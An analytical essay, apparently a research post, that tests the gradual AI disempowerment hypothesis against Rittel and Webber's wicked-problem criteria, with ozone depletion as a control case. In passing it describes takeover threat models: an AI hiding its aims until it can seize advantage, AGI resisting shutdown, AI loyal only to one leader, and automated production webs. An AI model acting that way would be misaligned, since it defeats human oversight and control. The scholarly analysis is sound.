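# Is gradual AI disempowerment a wicked problem? A test against Rittel and Webber's ten criteria

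## The two ideas: wicked problems and gradual disempowerment

A wicked problem is a social or policy problem with ten properties that two Berkeley professors, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, listed in 1973. Poverty and street crime were among their examples. "Wicked" here means tricky or malignant rather than evil. The opposite is a tame problem, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, which has a clear statement and a clear test of whether it is solved.

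Gradual disempowerment is a much newer idea, which six researchers set out in 2025. It is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces human labour and judgement, without any machine seizing power. By October 2026 it had reached mainstream news. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), CBS News quoted a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The headline suggests that it may be the hardest AI doom scenario to stop.

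A problem can be huge and hard to stop without being wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense, so testing whether gradual disempowerment is wicked requires a closer look at both ideas.

### Tame and wicked problems

Rittel taught design and Webber taught city planning. Rittel had been trying the idea out on colleagues since a seminar in 1967, and he and Webber presented a first version of their paper at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1969. The published version is Rittel and Webber (1973), *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*.

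The paper followed a decade of revolts in the United States over race, the universities and the war, which helps explain why it opens with the public's anger at professionals. In the courts, in the streets and in election campaigns, people were protesting against what schools taught, where engineers put highways and what urban renewal agencies wanted to do to their neighbourhoods. The timing puzzled Rittel and Webber because, by their account, the professions had a spectacular record. Professionals had paved the streets, piped clean water into virtually every building and all but ended the worst diseases. Those problems were easy in the sense that nearly everyone agreed on what counted as success. Once they were out of the way, people began to ask not only whether a programme was efficient but also who gained from it and who lost.

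Planners thought systems analysis, which had grown up around the military and the space programme, could solve this. Its method was to state the mission, gather information, analyse it and then work out a solution. In 1960 Charles Hitch, writing for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, urged analysts to examine their objectives as professionally as their models. A presidential commission published a set of national goals the same year, and government agencies later tried to install a budgeting system that required them to specify the outcomes they wanted. Rittel and Webber thought these efforts had achieved little. In their view, finding goals had turned out to be extraordinarily difficult, and two decades of experience had weakened analysts' confidence.

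Pesch and Vermaas (2020) point out in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* that Rittel and Webber criticize two kinds of planner. The first is the industrial-age expert, who diagnoses a problem and engineers a fix. The second is the postwar systems planner, who tries to trace causes and side effects through the whole of society, monitor the results and keep correcting course. Rittel and Webber thought nobody could build such an all-encompassing planning system, and they weren't sure anybody should want one. Pesch and Vermaas add that later writers on wicked problems have almost entirely forgotten this criticism of systems planning.

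Rittel and Webber argued that both styles of planning failed because planners had mistaken themselves for applied scientists. A mathematician with an equation, a chemist with an unknown compound and a chess player looking for checkmate in five moves all know what the task is and when they have finished it. Someone choosing the route of a freeway, adjusting a tax rate or changing a school curriculum knows neither. Rittel and Webber counted "nearly all public policy issues" as wicked. That category is very broad, and scholars have argued ever since about what their ten criteria identify.

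Rittel and Webber wrote that governments never solve wicked problems and at best "re-solve" them, over and over, by political judgement. They also warned that it is morally wrong for a planner to treat a wicked problem as a tame one, to tame it too early, or to deny that social problems are wicked.

Rittel and Webber use "planner" to mean whoever designs an intervention and is answerable for it. An intervention can be a law, a norm, an institution or a technical measure. The ten properties follow in the paper's order.

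1. Nobody can give a definitive formulation of a wicked problem, because the information a planner needs depends on the solution the planner has in mind.
2. Wicked problems have no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
3. Solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, rather than true or false.
4. There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution, because its consequences keep spreading for a practically unlimited time.
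5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation": planners have no chance to learn by trial and error, so every attempt counts significantly.
6. Nobody can list all the potential solutions, or all the moves that a plan may include.
7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique.
8. One can regard every wicked problem as a symptom of another problem.
9. People can explain a wicked problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines what kind of resolution they pursue.
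10. The planner has no right to be wrong.

The list reflects the fact that different groups want different things. Rittel and Webber knew of no theory that could determine which distribution of wealth or opportunity was best for a society as a whole. They wrote that Americans had once agreed almost universally that full employment, high productivity and plenty of consumer goods made up a strategy in which everybody won. By 1973 that agreement was weakening, partly because the poor, students and the retired were living on substitutes for wages, and people had to rethink what "employment" and a full-employment economy meant. This example is relevant again because gradual disempowerment concerns an economy that needs less and less human employment of any kind.

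### Six claims about losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds its hypothesis from six claims. The first is that today's societal systems broadly produce what people want. A societal system is a large arrangement, such as an economy, a culture or a state, that people act within and that shapes their lives. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, acknowledges wars and pollution but defends the claim on balance, because humanity has multiplied, grown richer and come to live longer. Kulveit and colleagues need only this modest version of the claim, because they are interested in what keeps the systems producing what people want. They insist that this doesn't happen automatically.

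Their second claim is that people keep societal systems aligned with human interests, both explicitly and implicitly. Explicit influence is the deliberate steering of a societal system. For example, if a coffee chain starts selling bad coffee or behaving badly, its customers can go elsewhere or organise a boycott, and voters can press for a law. Implicit influence is the influence people have because a societal system needs their work, taxes or cooperation to function. The coffee chain needs people to pick the beans, drive the lorries and make the coffee, so it has to offer them enough to make them turn up, and they spend what they earn on things they like. Nobody has to intend any of this for it to work. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

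In practice the two are hard to separate. A strike is deliberate, so it counts as explicit influence, but it only hurts an employer who needs the strikers' labor.

The third claim rests on that entanglement. If machines pick, drive and pour, the chain no longer needs to keep workers willing to turn up, and workers can't put pressure on it by striking. Customers can still boycott it, but only if they have money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect explicit and implicit influence to weaken together as a societal system relies less on human labour and thought. By the same reasoning, they argue that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' work, has little incentive to make sure those citizens have a say.

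Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment differs from past abuses by states because enough automation might remove a limit those states faced. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide without any help from AI, but even they depended on people. That dependence gave people some influence over them, and societal systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

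The fourth claim is that some incentives are already bad for people, and AI systems may follow them more effectively than human employees do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make ever more addictive content, which reshapes what people want and may eventually be used to influence how they vote. In such a case, the AI is successfully doing what the company asked for, not malfunctioning.

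People would let things get that far mostly because delegating works, at each step, for whoever does it. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, so its competitors adopt them too. Politicians with AI advisers win elections. None of these early adopters feels disempowered, because they are succeeding. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they don't understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure to delegate will eventually lose their positions to those who give in. A single firm or government that sees the danger is therefore in a poor position to act on it alone.

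The handover could begin before any company runs without human employees. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI models, suggests that human workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. These teams could win because they are more efficient, even as their work drifts from the values that people working without AI would have expressed. Economically and culturally important work could then become less aligned with human values while people still hold the jobs, so employment figures would not show the change.

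The fifth claim is that societal systems affect one another, so that trouble in one makes trouble in the others more likely. This is Kulveit and colleagues' answer to the objection that people would notice their disempowerment and stop it. People could try to protect their economic power through the state and culture, by passing laws or encouraging disapproval of replacing people. But companies that profit from replacing people have a strong reason to spend some of those profits on influencing policy and public opinion, and if they succeed, they will have more to spend. States may also gain unprecedented influence over culture through AI, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against the state or the companies. However, the links between systems could also help people keep their influence. Voters who still have power could use it early to limit what companies gain by replacing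 people, which would protect their influence elsewhere too. The pessimistic version therefore also has to assume that economic pressure moves faster than the political response.

The sixth claim is that if several societal systems drift away from human preferences together, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed conference version, calls the loss "effectively irreversible" and classes it as an existential catastrophe, roughly a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

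That last claim covers two different outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence over what happens. They might live comfortably on dividends or state payments, for example, but have no say in anything important. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs, perhaps because the owners of automated industries outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment might well lead to absolute disempowerment, since people without influence are badly placed to defend their incomes, though it wouldn't have to. Few people would dispute that absolute disempowerment is a catastrophe, but whether relative disempowerment is one is debatable. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly.

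### A slow loss, and so far a hypothesis

In the more familiar scenario of losing control to AI, a system develops its own aims, perhaps hides them from its makers until it is strong enough, and then acts suddenly to secure a decisive advantage. Gradual disempowerment can happen even if each AI system does just what its owner wants, with no deception, power-seeking or coordination among machines. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that it isn't enough to align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions, the aim of much technical work on AI safety. There may also be no plot to expose, and no particular day on which control passes from people to machines. Both scenarios can still lead to the same outcome, including human extinction, and 80,000 Hours finds it difficult to separate their probabilities.

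Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about the future. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and other work, such as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), disputes the reasoning behind them.

Labour's falling share of US output is weak evidence of gradual disempowerment at best. We would expect such a fall if the hypothesis were true, since implicit influence comes from being needed. According to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, official statistics put labour's share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the fall has been under way for about twenty-five years, most of which had nothing to do with modern AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, places the record before the AI boom and cites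 the economist Gregory Daco, who says that the recent productivity gains also predate AI. A smaller share of income also isn't the same as less influence. The figures do show that workers' share of income can shrink a long way for other reasons, which will make AI's contribution harder to recognise if it comes.

It might not matter which of the ten criteria gradual disempowerment meets. If nearly every public policy issue is wicked, including the tax rate and the school curriculum, then we learn little by calling gradual disempowerment wicked too.

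The answer could still matter. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but they suggest, among other things, metrics that track human and AI influence across the economy, culture and politics, and plans for spotting the warning signs. That looks much like the all-encompassing monitoring that Rittel and Webber thought unattainable. If gradual disempowerment is wicked in a strict sense, Rittel and Webber's reasons for doubt apply here too. If it fails some of the criteria, parts of it may be more manageable than predictions of doom suggest, and calling it wicked would only discourage people from working on them.

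Gradual disempowerment also fits the idea of a wicked problem poorly in one respect. Rittel and Webber could accept that nobody ever solves a social problem, because somebody can always re-solve it. When a poverty programme fails, voters and officials can still argue about it and try something else. Gradual disempowerment would take away people's ability to do that, unlike any of the examples in the 1973 paper.

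## What counts as passing or failing a criterion

A researcher can easily write a paragraph about each of Rittel and Webber's ten criteria and conclude that a problem is wicked. Researchers have done this with plastic pollution, and people have also called corporate strategy, software design and urban poverty wicked. In *De lömska lömska problemen*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025) found about 2,000 articles on Google Scholar with "wicked problem" in the title, and more than 90,000 that use the term. They think the word itself is part of the attraction. A wicked problem seems to deserve research time and money, and a tame one sounds dull. People who study a problem therefore have little reason to look for criteria that it fails.

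### A list that fits everything or almost nothing

In *Wicked Problems*, Arrhenius and Roussos (2021) object that the ten criteria are too vague to pick out a definite class of problems. Depending on how broadly the criteria are read, either every social problem is wicked or almost none is. In their 2025 paper, they go through the list and show how this happens.

The second criterion is that a wicked problem has no stopping rule. Arrhenius and Roussos point out that people run out of time, money or patience on all sorts of problems, including trivial ones. Even tidying a garage meets this criterion.

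The fourth criterion is that nobody can fully test a solution, because its consequences keep spreading. Arrhenius and Roussos compare this to a well-known objection to consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong because of its results. The objection is that we can't foresee the long-run results of anything we do. If so, the criterion applies to every problem and can't separate wicked ones from tame ones. Rittel and Webber give no reason to think that only some problems have endless consequences.

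Uniqueness, the seventh criterion, has a similar weakness. Rittel and Webber give the example of a San Francisco planner who can't simply reuse another city's subway plans. Arrhenius and Roussos agree but reply that the planner can still learn from other subways. Every problem meets the criterion if "unique" means different from all others in some respect, but hardly any does if it means that nothing learned elsewhere is useful.

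Arrhenius and Roussos conclude that criteria 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 seem to hold for all social policy problems, and ask why anyone should then call such problems wicked. C. West Churchman raised this doubt in 1967, after hearing an early presentation of the idea. He wrote that the only problems that weren't wicked seemed to be in places of play, such as nursery schools and universities.

Rittel and Webber might not have minded if a criterion applied to every policy, since they were attacking a style of planning. Arrhenius and Roussos cite Catrien Termeer, who argues that the ten claims began as arguments against a supposedly fully rational approach to policy, and that later readers turned them into the marks of a special type of problem. If Termeer is right, much of the confusion makes sense, because a claim that applies to every policy is a stronger argument against planning by algorithm but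 can't distinguish wicked problems from others.

The list also leaves out political conflict, which Arrhenius and Roussos find odd because it is one of the most discussed features of wicked problems. Climate policy is bitterly contested in some countries, while the over-fertilisation of lakes and seas, which is also complex, is far less political. So even a careful count of the criteria a problem meets would be only a partial guide to how hard it is to act on.

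For a narrow view, Arrhenius and Roussos cite the American political scientist Guy Peters, who argued in 2017 that relatively few of the problems governments face are wicked in the full sense. Peters required a problem to meet all ten criteria, plus some further ones. He had once called food policy wicked, but he came to think that he had stretched the concept. He decided that the central question in food policy, how to grow enough safe and nutritious food for a growing population, is fairly clear. It even has a sort of true solution, which is that people have enough to eat. But he admitted that somebody who cares about genetically modified crops or local production could reach the opposite verdict on the same criterion. He blamed the lack of coding rules that specify what evidence would show that a criterion holds.

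Peters also ran a pilot study, adding questions to the University of Gothenburg's international survey of experts. Respondents rated how wicked, or at least how difficult to manage, they considered environmental problems, social policy problems and policy-making in general. The scores were around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Environmental problems scored no higher than social ones, although climate change is the standard example of a wicked problem. Peters worried that respondents might only be rating difficulty, so he proposed giving half of a later sample a short description of wicked problems and the other half none.

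*Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (Peters and Tarpey, 2019) reports a survey of policy experts, who saw few policy problems, if any, as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. Peters and Tarpey concluded that the concept doesn't seem useful as a strict category, but that the presence or absence of a particular attribute could help people understand a problem and design solutions for it. Their survey measures perceptions, so it can't prove that no problem has all the attributes, but it should make us suspicious of a score of ten out of ten.

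### The wrong comparison

The other objection to the list is that it rests on a false picture of science. Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, argue that many scientists lack the clear task and clear finishing point that Rittel and Webber thought they had. Climate modellers, for instance, disagree about how to estimate how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Their disagreements look technical, but the resulting estimates matter a great deal morally and politically.

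Arrhenius and Roussos also think that Rittel and Webber underrated social science when they wrote in 1973 that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail". Social scientists have since spent decades studying the causes of social problems and the effects of policies, partly through field experiments. If people call problems wicked partly because they misjudge what social science can do, far fewer problems may be wicked than people claim. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, go further and reject the concept altogether.

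This charge weakens the individual criteria less than Arrhenius and Roussos suggest, since a planner may have no stopping rule whether or not chemists have one. But it does undermine the comparison that makes the list persuasive. Any policy problem looks wicked next to a chess puzzle, and so do many problems in physics. To learn something about gradual disempowerment, we have to compare it with another real policy problem.

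Defenders of the list reply to the complaint about vagueness that the criteria are meant to offer insight to someone who has to judge whether a problem is wicked, not to determine wickedness objectively. Gruetzemacher (2018) makes this point in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, drawing on the management scholar John Camillus. It seems reasonable, since few social concepts come with a mechanical test, and it fits with Peters and Tarpey's view that single attributes can be useful. But a judgement still has to be able to go either way. If no finding about a problem could persuade us that a criterion doesn't hold, we learn only that the problem is difficult, which we usually knew already.

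### Earlier applications to AI

Several writers have called AI, or some part of it, a wicked problem, but most never considered that it might fail a criterion.

Gruetzemacher lists all ten criteria in a table but doesn't apply them. Instead he uses four features that Kelly Levin and her colleagues proposed for "super wicked" problems such as climate change: time is running out, no central authority exists, the people trying to end the problem are also causing it, and decision makers prefer short-term benefits despite strong evidence of later harm. He finds all four in the military use of AI, in job losses from automation, and in strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks.

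His entry on job losses is the closest to gradual disempowerment. He argues that the economic incentives to automate are so strong that regulation would only hurt the country that adopted it, and that managing the problem is the only realistic aim. This is a serious point, but his scheme has no category for problems that aren't wicked. Even his least worrying class, which includes the automation of healthcare systems, is made up of ordinary wicked problems.

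Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, goes through all ten criteria and finds that AGI meets every one. Doker writes that nobody had applied the theory to AGI before, although Gruetzemacher had done something close to it seven years earlier. The result depends partly on changing what the criteria are about. For example, Rittel and Webber's "no stopping rule" criterion concerns the planner's work, but Doker applies it to the technology, saying that AGI would have no natural end-point in its development and might resist attempts to shut it down. That may be true, and it would be alarming, but it is a different claim, and computers also have no natural end-point in their development.

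The same thing happens with the first criterion. Doker eventually makes Rittel and Webber's point, that the problem and its solution depend on each other, but spends most of the discussion on the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. People can disagree about what counts as AGI and still agree on whether a particular system should control a power grid. On the fifth criterion, Doker adds the irreversible decisions that an AGI might make to the irreversible decisions of its regulators, but Rittel and Webber had only the second kind in mind.

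Doker follows Rittel and Webber's list more closely on the third criterion, that solutions are good or bad rather than true or false. The evidence is the Moral Machine experiment, in which people from different countries disagreed about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Better measurement wouldn't settle this conflict of values. But Doker also cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's view that all new technologies pose wicked problems. If Marchant is right, classing AGI as a wicked problem shows only that it is new.

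Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* uses "wicked problem" more loosely. The conclusion to its chapter on complex systems calls AI safety a wicked problem because it will probably need continuing, coordinated effort and flexible strategies, unlike a mathematical puzzle that can be solved once and for all. This is sensible advice, but it could also be given about public health or road safety, and it doesn't depend on testing AI safety against the ten criteria.

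The exception is Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), who review ten problems that people would need to solve for AI to have turned out well by 2050, and ask whether they are wicked, in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. They start with a public problem that isn't wicked, supplying a city with water and sewers. The job is huge, but engineers understand it well and can design something close to the best system. Planning a city's mass transit, by contrast, involves many more choices, each of which may have both good and bad consequences.

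Leech and colleagues think some of the ten problems resemble tame ones, such as building sewers. Researchers trying to overcome the technical limits of current AI have agreed standards for judging whether a new method works, and they can test it, so this problem fails two of Rittel and Webber's criteria for wickedness. By contrast, working out what it means to be human in an age of AI has no stopping rule. Leech and colleagues also regard problems that directly involve values, such as governing AI and aligning it with human goals, as better candidates for wickedness. They don't separately assess economic disruption, which is where Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment begins.

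The paper by Leech and colleagues is the most useful precedent, because it shows that a problem can meet some of the criteria and not others. But it discusses only some of them, and its main claim is that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the ten problems are not wicked. This carries the opposite risk to Doker's approach, because almost any problem becomes tame if we narrow it enough. For example, we could replace gradual disempowerment with the goal of raising labour's share of US output back to 60 per cent. This goal has a clear stopping rule, but a government could reach it and still leave people with little influence over anything important. Rittel and Webber's warning against taming a problem too early applies here.

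### Weak and strong readings

A fair test has to fix the meaning of each criterion before applying it. One way is to state a weak reading, which almost every policy problem meets, and a strong reading, which only some meet.

The strong reading of a criterion should be one that some problems can meet, because a reading that no problem can meet is as useless as one that every problem meets. For example, on the weak reading of uniqueness, a problem is unique if it differs in some way from every other. A city's sewers are unique in this sense, since no other city has quite the same hills and streets. On a reasonable strong reading, a problem is unique if some difference matters so much that methods that worked elsewhere can't be relied on. City sewers fail this reading because engineers reuse the same methods all over the world, but some other problems would pass.

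Both readings should stay with Rittel and Webber's subject, the position of a planner facing a problem. The newness of an AI system, or the difficulty of switching it off, matters only if it changes what the planner can know or do. Each reading should also cover the whole problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, not just the part that is easiest to handle. Because gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis, the test is whether the problem would meet the criterion if events went as they expect. A good fit would not be evidence that gradual disempowerment will happen.

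### The ozone layer as a control

A control case helps guard against biased readings of the criteria. Ozone depletion is a good choice because it was a real political problem, with a worldwide cause and powerful industries involved, and governments have largely brought it under control. Rittel and Webber also can't have chosen their criteria with it in mind, because scientists discovered the threat a year after the criteria were published.

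In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and chemical companies disputed the warning for years. In May 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which at first committed countries only to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to end nearly all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

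Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments keep their current policies.

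Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol again in 2016. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. So a problem isn't necessarily hopeless when its solution has unwelcome side effects and needs policing.

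If ozone depletion and gradual disempowerment both meet a criterion on the weak reading, we learn almost nothing. If both meet it on the strong reading, the criterion does fit gradual disempowerment, but that doesn't justify much pessimism, because governments dealt with ozone depletion anyway. The informative cases are those in which only one of the two problems meets the criterion.

Hindsight makes the comparison with ozone somewhat unfair, because solved problems tend to look tamer than they did at the time. In 1974 nobody had measured a hole over Antarctica, and it wasn't clear how quickly companies could replace CFCs. Where hindsight affects the answer, the better comparison is with ozone as it looked to the negotiators in 1987. Ozone was also an unusually favourable case, with a few large producers and a fairly short list of chemicals to control. We can use one control to find a criterion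 that is too easy to meet, but not to estimate how policy problems in general would score.

### Four verdicts

The two readings allow four verdicts on each criterion.

| Verdict | Does the problem meet the weak reading? | Does it meet the strong reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Fits | Yes | Yes |
| Fits in part | Yes | For some parts or versions of the problem, but not for others |
| Fits only on the weak reading | Yes | No |
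| Fails | No | No |

The verdict "fits in part" is needed because gradual disempowerment covers several different things. A criterion might hold for relative disempowerment, in which people still live comfortably, but not for absolute disempowerment, or for culture but not for the economy. Without a statement of which part fits, the verdict would be a way to avoid answering.

Adding up the verdicts into a score out of ten would be a mistake. Arrhenius and Roussos point out that Rittel and Webber never explained whether a problem needs all ten properties to be wicked or only some. The criteria also overlap. Doker notes, for instance, that the lack of a final test partly follows from the lack of a clear formulation and a stopping rule, so a problem that meets those two criteria is likely to meet the third as well. Some criteria also matter much more than others to someone trying to prevent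 gradual disempowerment. Being unable to learn from mistakes is a far worse obstacle than being unable to list every possible policy in advance.

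## Is there one definitive formulation, and one correct explanation? (criteria 1 and 9)

Most efforts to solve a problem start by stating what the problem is and explaining why it exists. If the first and ninth criteria hold, planners facing a wicked problem can't start there, because it has no definitive formulation and no single correct explanation.

### Why the statement can't come first

Rittel and Webber argue for the first criterion roughly like this:

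1. A definitive formulation contains everything a planner needs to know to understand the problem and solve it.
2. What a planner needs to know depends on which solution the planner has in mind.
3. So a planner who wanted to write everything down in advance would first need a list of every conceivable solution.
4. Nobody has such a list.
5. So nobody can write a definitive formulation before starting on a solution.

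The fourth step is the sixth criterion on their list, so this argument is only as good as the case for that criterion.

Rittel and Webber use poverty as an example. Poverty is partly a matter of low income, but low income might come from a weak economy or from workers' lack of skills. If the problem is skills, the planner has to find out where the schools are failing. If it is poor health, the planner has to study health services instead. A planner who blames mental health services will ask whether there are enough community centres, then whether their staff have the right training, and may never collect the regional investment figures that someone who blamed the economy would want first.

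Rittel and Webber conclude that "the formulation of a wicked problem is the problem", meaning that whoever finds the cause has also found the solution. This seems too strong. Someone who learns that bad mental health services keep people poor knows that the services should improve, which Rittel and Webber admit is trivial, but doesn't yet know how to improve them. Finding the cause also points to a solution in problems that aren't wicked. Once chemists knew that CFCs destroy ozone, it was just as obvious that the remedy was to release fewer of them, and governments managed that problem fairly well. The second step of the argument, that what you need to know depends on what you plan to do, is more useful.

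On a weak reading of that step, some of the information a planner needs depends on the solution. Even sewer design meets this reading, since an engineer needs to know the price of electricity to use pumps and the slope of the ground to rely on gravity. On a strong reading, people who agreed on all the causes would still disagree about how to state the problem, because each statement suits a different kind of remedy. Ozone depletion doesn't meet the strong reading. The negotiators in 1987 fought over costs and deadlines, but the aim was to put less chlorine into the stratosphere, and the same measurements were useful whether a government taxed, rationed or banned CFCs.

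### Four ways to state the loss of influence

In the version tested here, the problem is that societal systems stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour about 60 per cent, so today's economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. They expect firms to replace those people with AI partly because it is easy to copy and never tires. Employers also have a legal duty to respect minimum wages and safety rules and pay social security contributions, and almost nothing comparable applies to AI. Expectations add to the pressure, because if students think AI will soon do accounting, fewer train as accountants, and firms then need AI more. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as building ever more computing centres, while GDP keeps growing.

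Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a collapse instead. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller harms from AI weakens society until some trigger causes a breakdown from which it can't recover. In her scenario, set in 2040, AI propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers get in through household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together. Although the two accounts end very differently, *Why do we need social singularity?* treats them as one class and faults both for leaving out feedback that would slow the process.

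The third version is about industries that trade only with each other. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story that begins with software for helping managers make decisions. Managers soon find that it can do almost their whole job, and companies that insist on keeping people fall behind. Life gets better for most people at first, and many of those who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire on. But automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies, which answer faster. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can supply all its own needs. Critch and Russell call this a "production web". Its companies no longer have any commercial reason to look after people, and by the time everybody agrees that they are doing harm, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies go on to use up farmland,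 drinking water and even oxygen.

In the fourth version, some people gain power while others lose it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, point out that anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. A leader with enough AI could replace them with systems loyal only to that leader. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warns that slower processes could also leave a small elite in control of political and economic decisions without a coup.

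| Formulation | Remedy it suggests | Data it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Societal systems stop needing people (Kulveit and colleagues) | Protect human influence in the economy, culture and the state | Labour's share of income, consumer spending, how many decisions AI makes |
| Small harms build up until society collapses (Kasirzadeh) | A network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do | Critical thresholds, how harms add to each other, early signs of instability |
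| Automated industries trade only with each other (Critch and Russell) | Regulation of algorithms like that of food and drugs, and worldwide oversight | Companies' use of computing and communications, whether people can still shut the industries down |
| A few people gather power (Davidson and colleagues) | Rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, shared access to AI, several independent suppliers | Who controls the strongest AI systems, and whose orders they follow |

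A cautious planner might try all four remedies at once. This would partly work, since honest reports on who runs how much AI would be useful under every version of the problem. But the remedies also conflict. Kasirzadeh wants societal systems to be harder to break, while Kulveit and colleagues see the risk of collapse as one of the limits on abuse and fear losing it. On their account, people might be trapped in the kind of automated economy she would consider a success, one that never breaks down.

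Worldwide oversight has a similar problem. An institution strong enough to shut down automated industries everywhere would attract anyone who wanted to rule, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards they find inconvenient. One remedy for concentrated power is to give several branches of government the best AI systems, but that would spread AI through the state faster, which is how people lose influence in the first version.

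### One problem with several causes?

None of this has to mean that the problem is wicked. Perhaps the four versions are rival hypotheses about what might cause a single, well-stated problem. A fever can come from malaria or from flu, and doctors test for and treat the two differently, but they can still say what a fever is.

Some papers state the problem fairly well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that we should worry about the end state rather than any one route to it. It describes a route with no competition and no bad goals, in which a single AI system that has to look after human welfare still finds it rational to leave people with authority in name only.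 Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, includes gradual loss of control among six risks to break down into a hazard, an event and a consequence, as a safety engineer would.

This reply works for two of the four versions. The production web is close to an extreme case of an economy that doesn't need people, and evidence about how automated companies trade could show whether that route is realistic. The other two versions have different endings. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would be a catastrophe even if people kept all their influence until the day before. When a few people gather power, they have more influence than anyone in history. Evidence about causes can't settle whether this counts as human disempowerment, because that depends on whether we care about humanity as a whole or about most of the people in it.

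It is fair to object that these two are neighbouring problems, and that adding them makes gradual disempowerment look more wicked than it is. Kulveit and colleagues themselves separate power that passes to AI systems from power that a small group of people holds. But the same difficulty arises within their own account of relative disempowerment, because people disagree about what "meaningful" influence is. A pensioner might live comfortably on a state payment funded by AI profits and vote every four years for politicians who do what their AI advisers recommend. Someone who mainly wants to protect incomes will think this pensioner has lost little, while someone who wants people to make the decisions will think the pensioner has lost nearly everything. They could agree on every fact about how this came about and still want different data, since the first would track what the payment buys and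 the second would track how often an election changes a decision.

### What the economic models pin down

Economists have stated parts of the problem much more exactly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model competing firms that replace workers who are also customers. Suppose a task costs *w* in wages or *c* with AI, so a firm that automates it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The displaced worker then spends less, so the firms in the sector lose *ℓ* in sales. With *N* equal firms, the firm that automates bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this loss, and its rivals bear the rest. If each further task is harder to automate, at a rate *k*, the firm will automate a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The share that would maximise the firms' joint profits is only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

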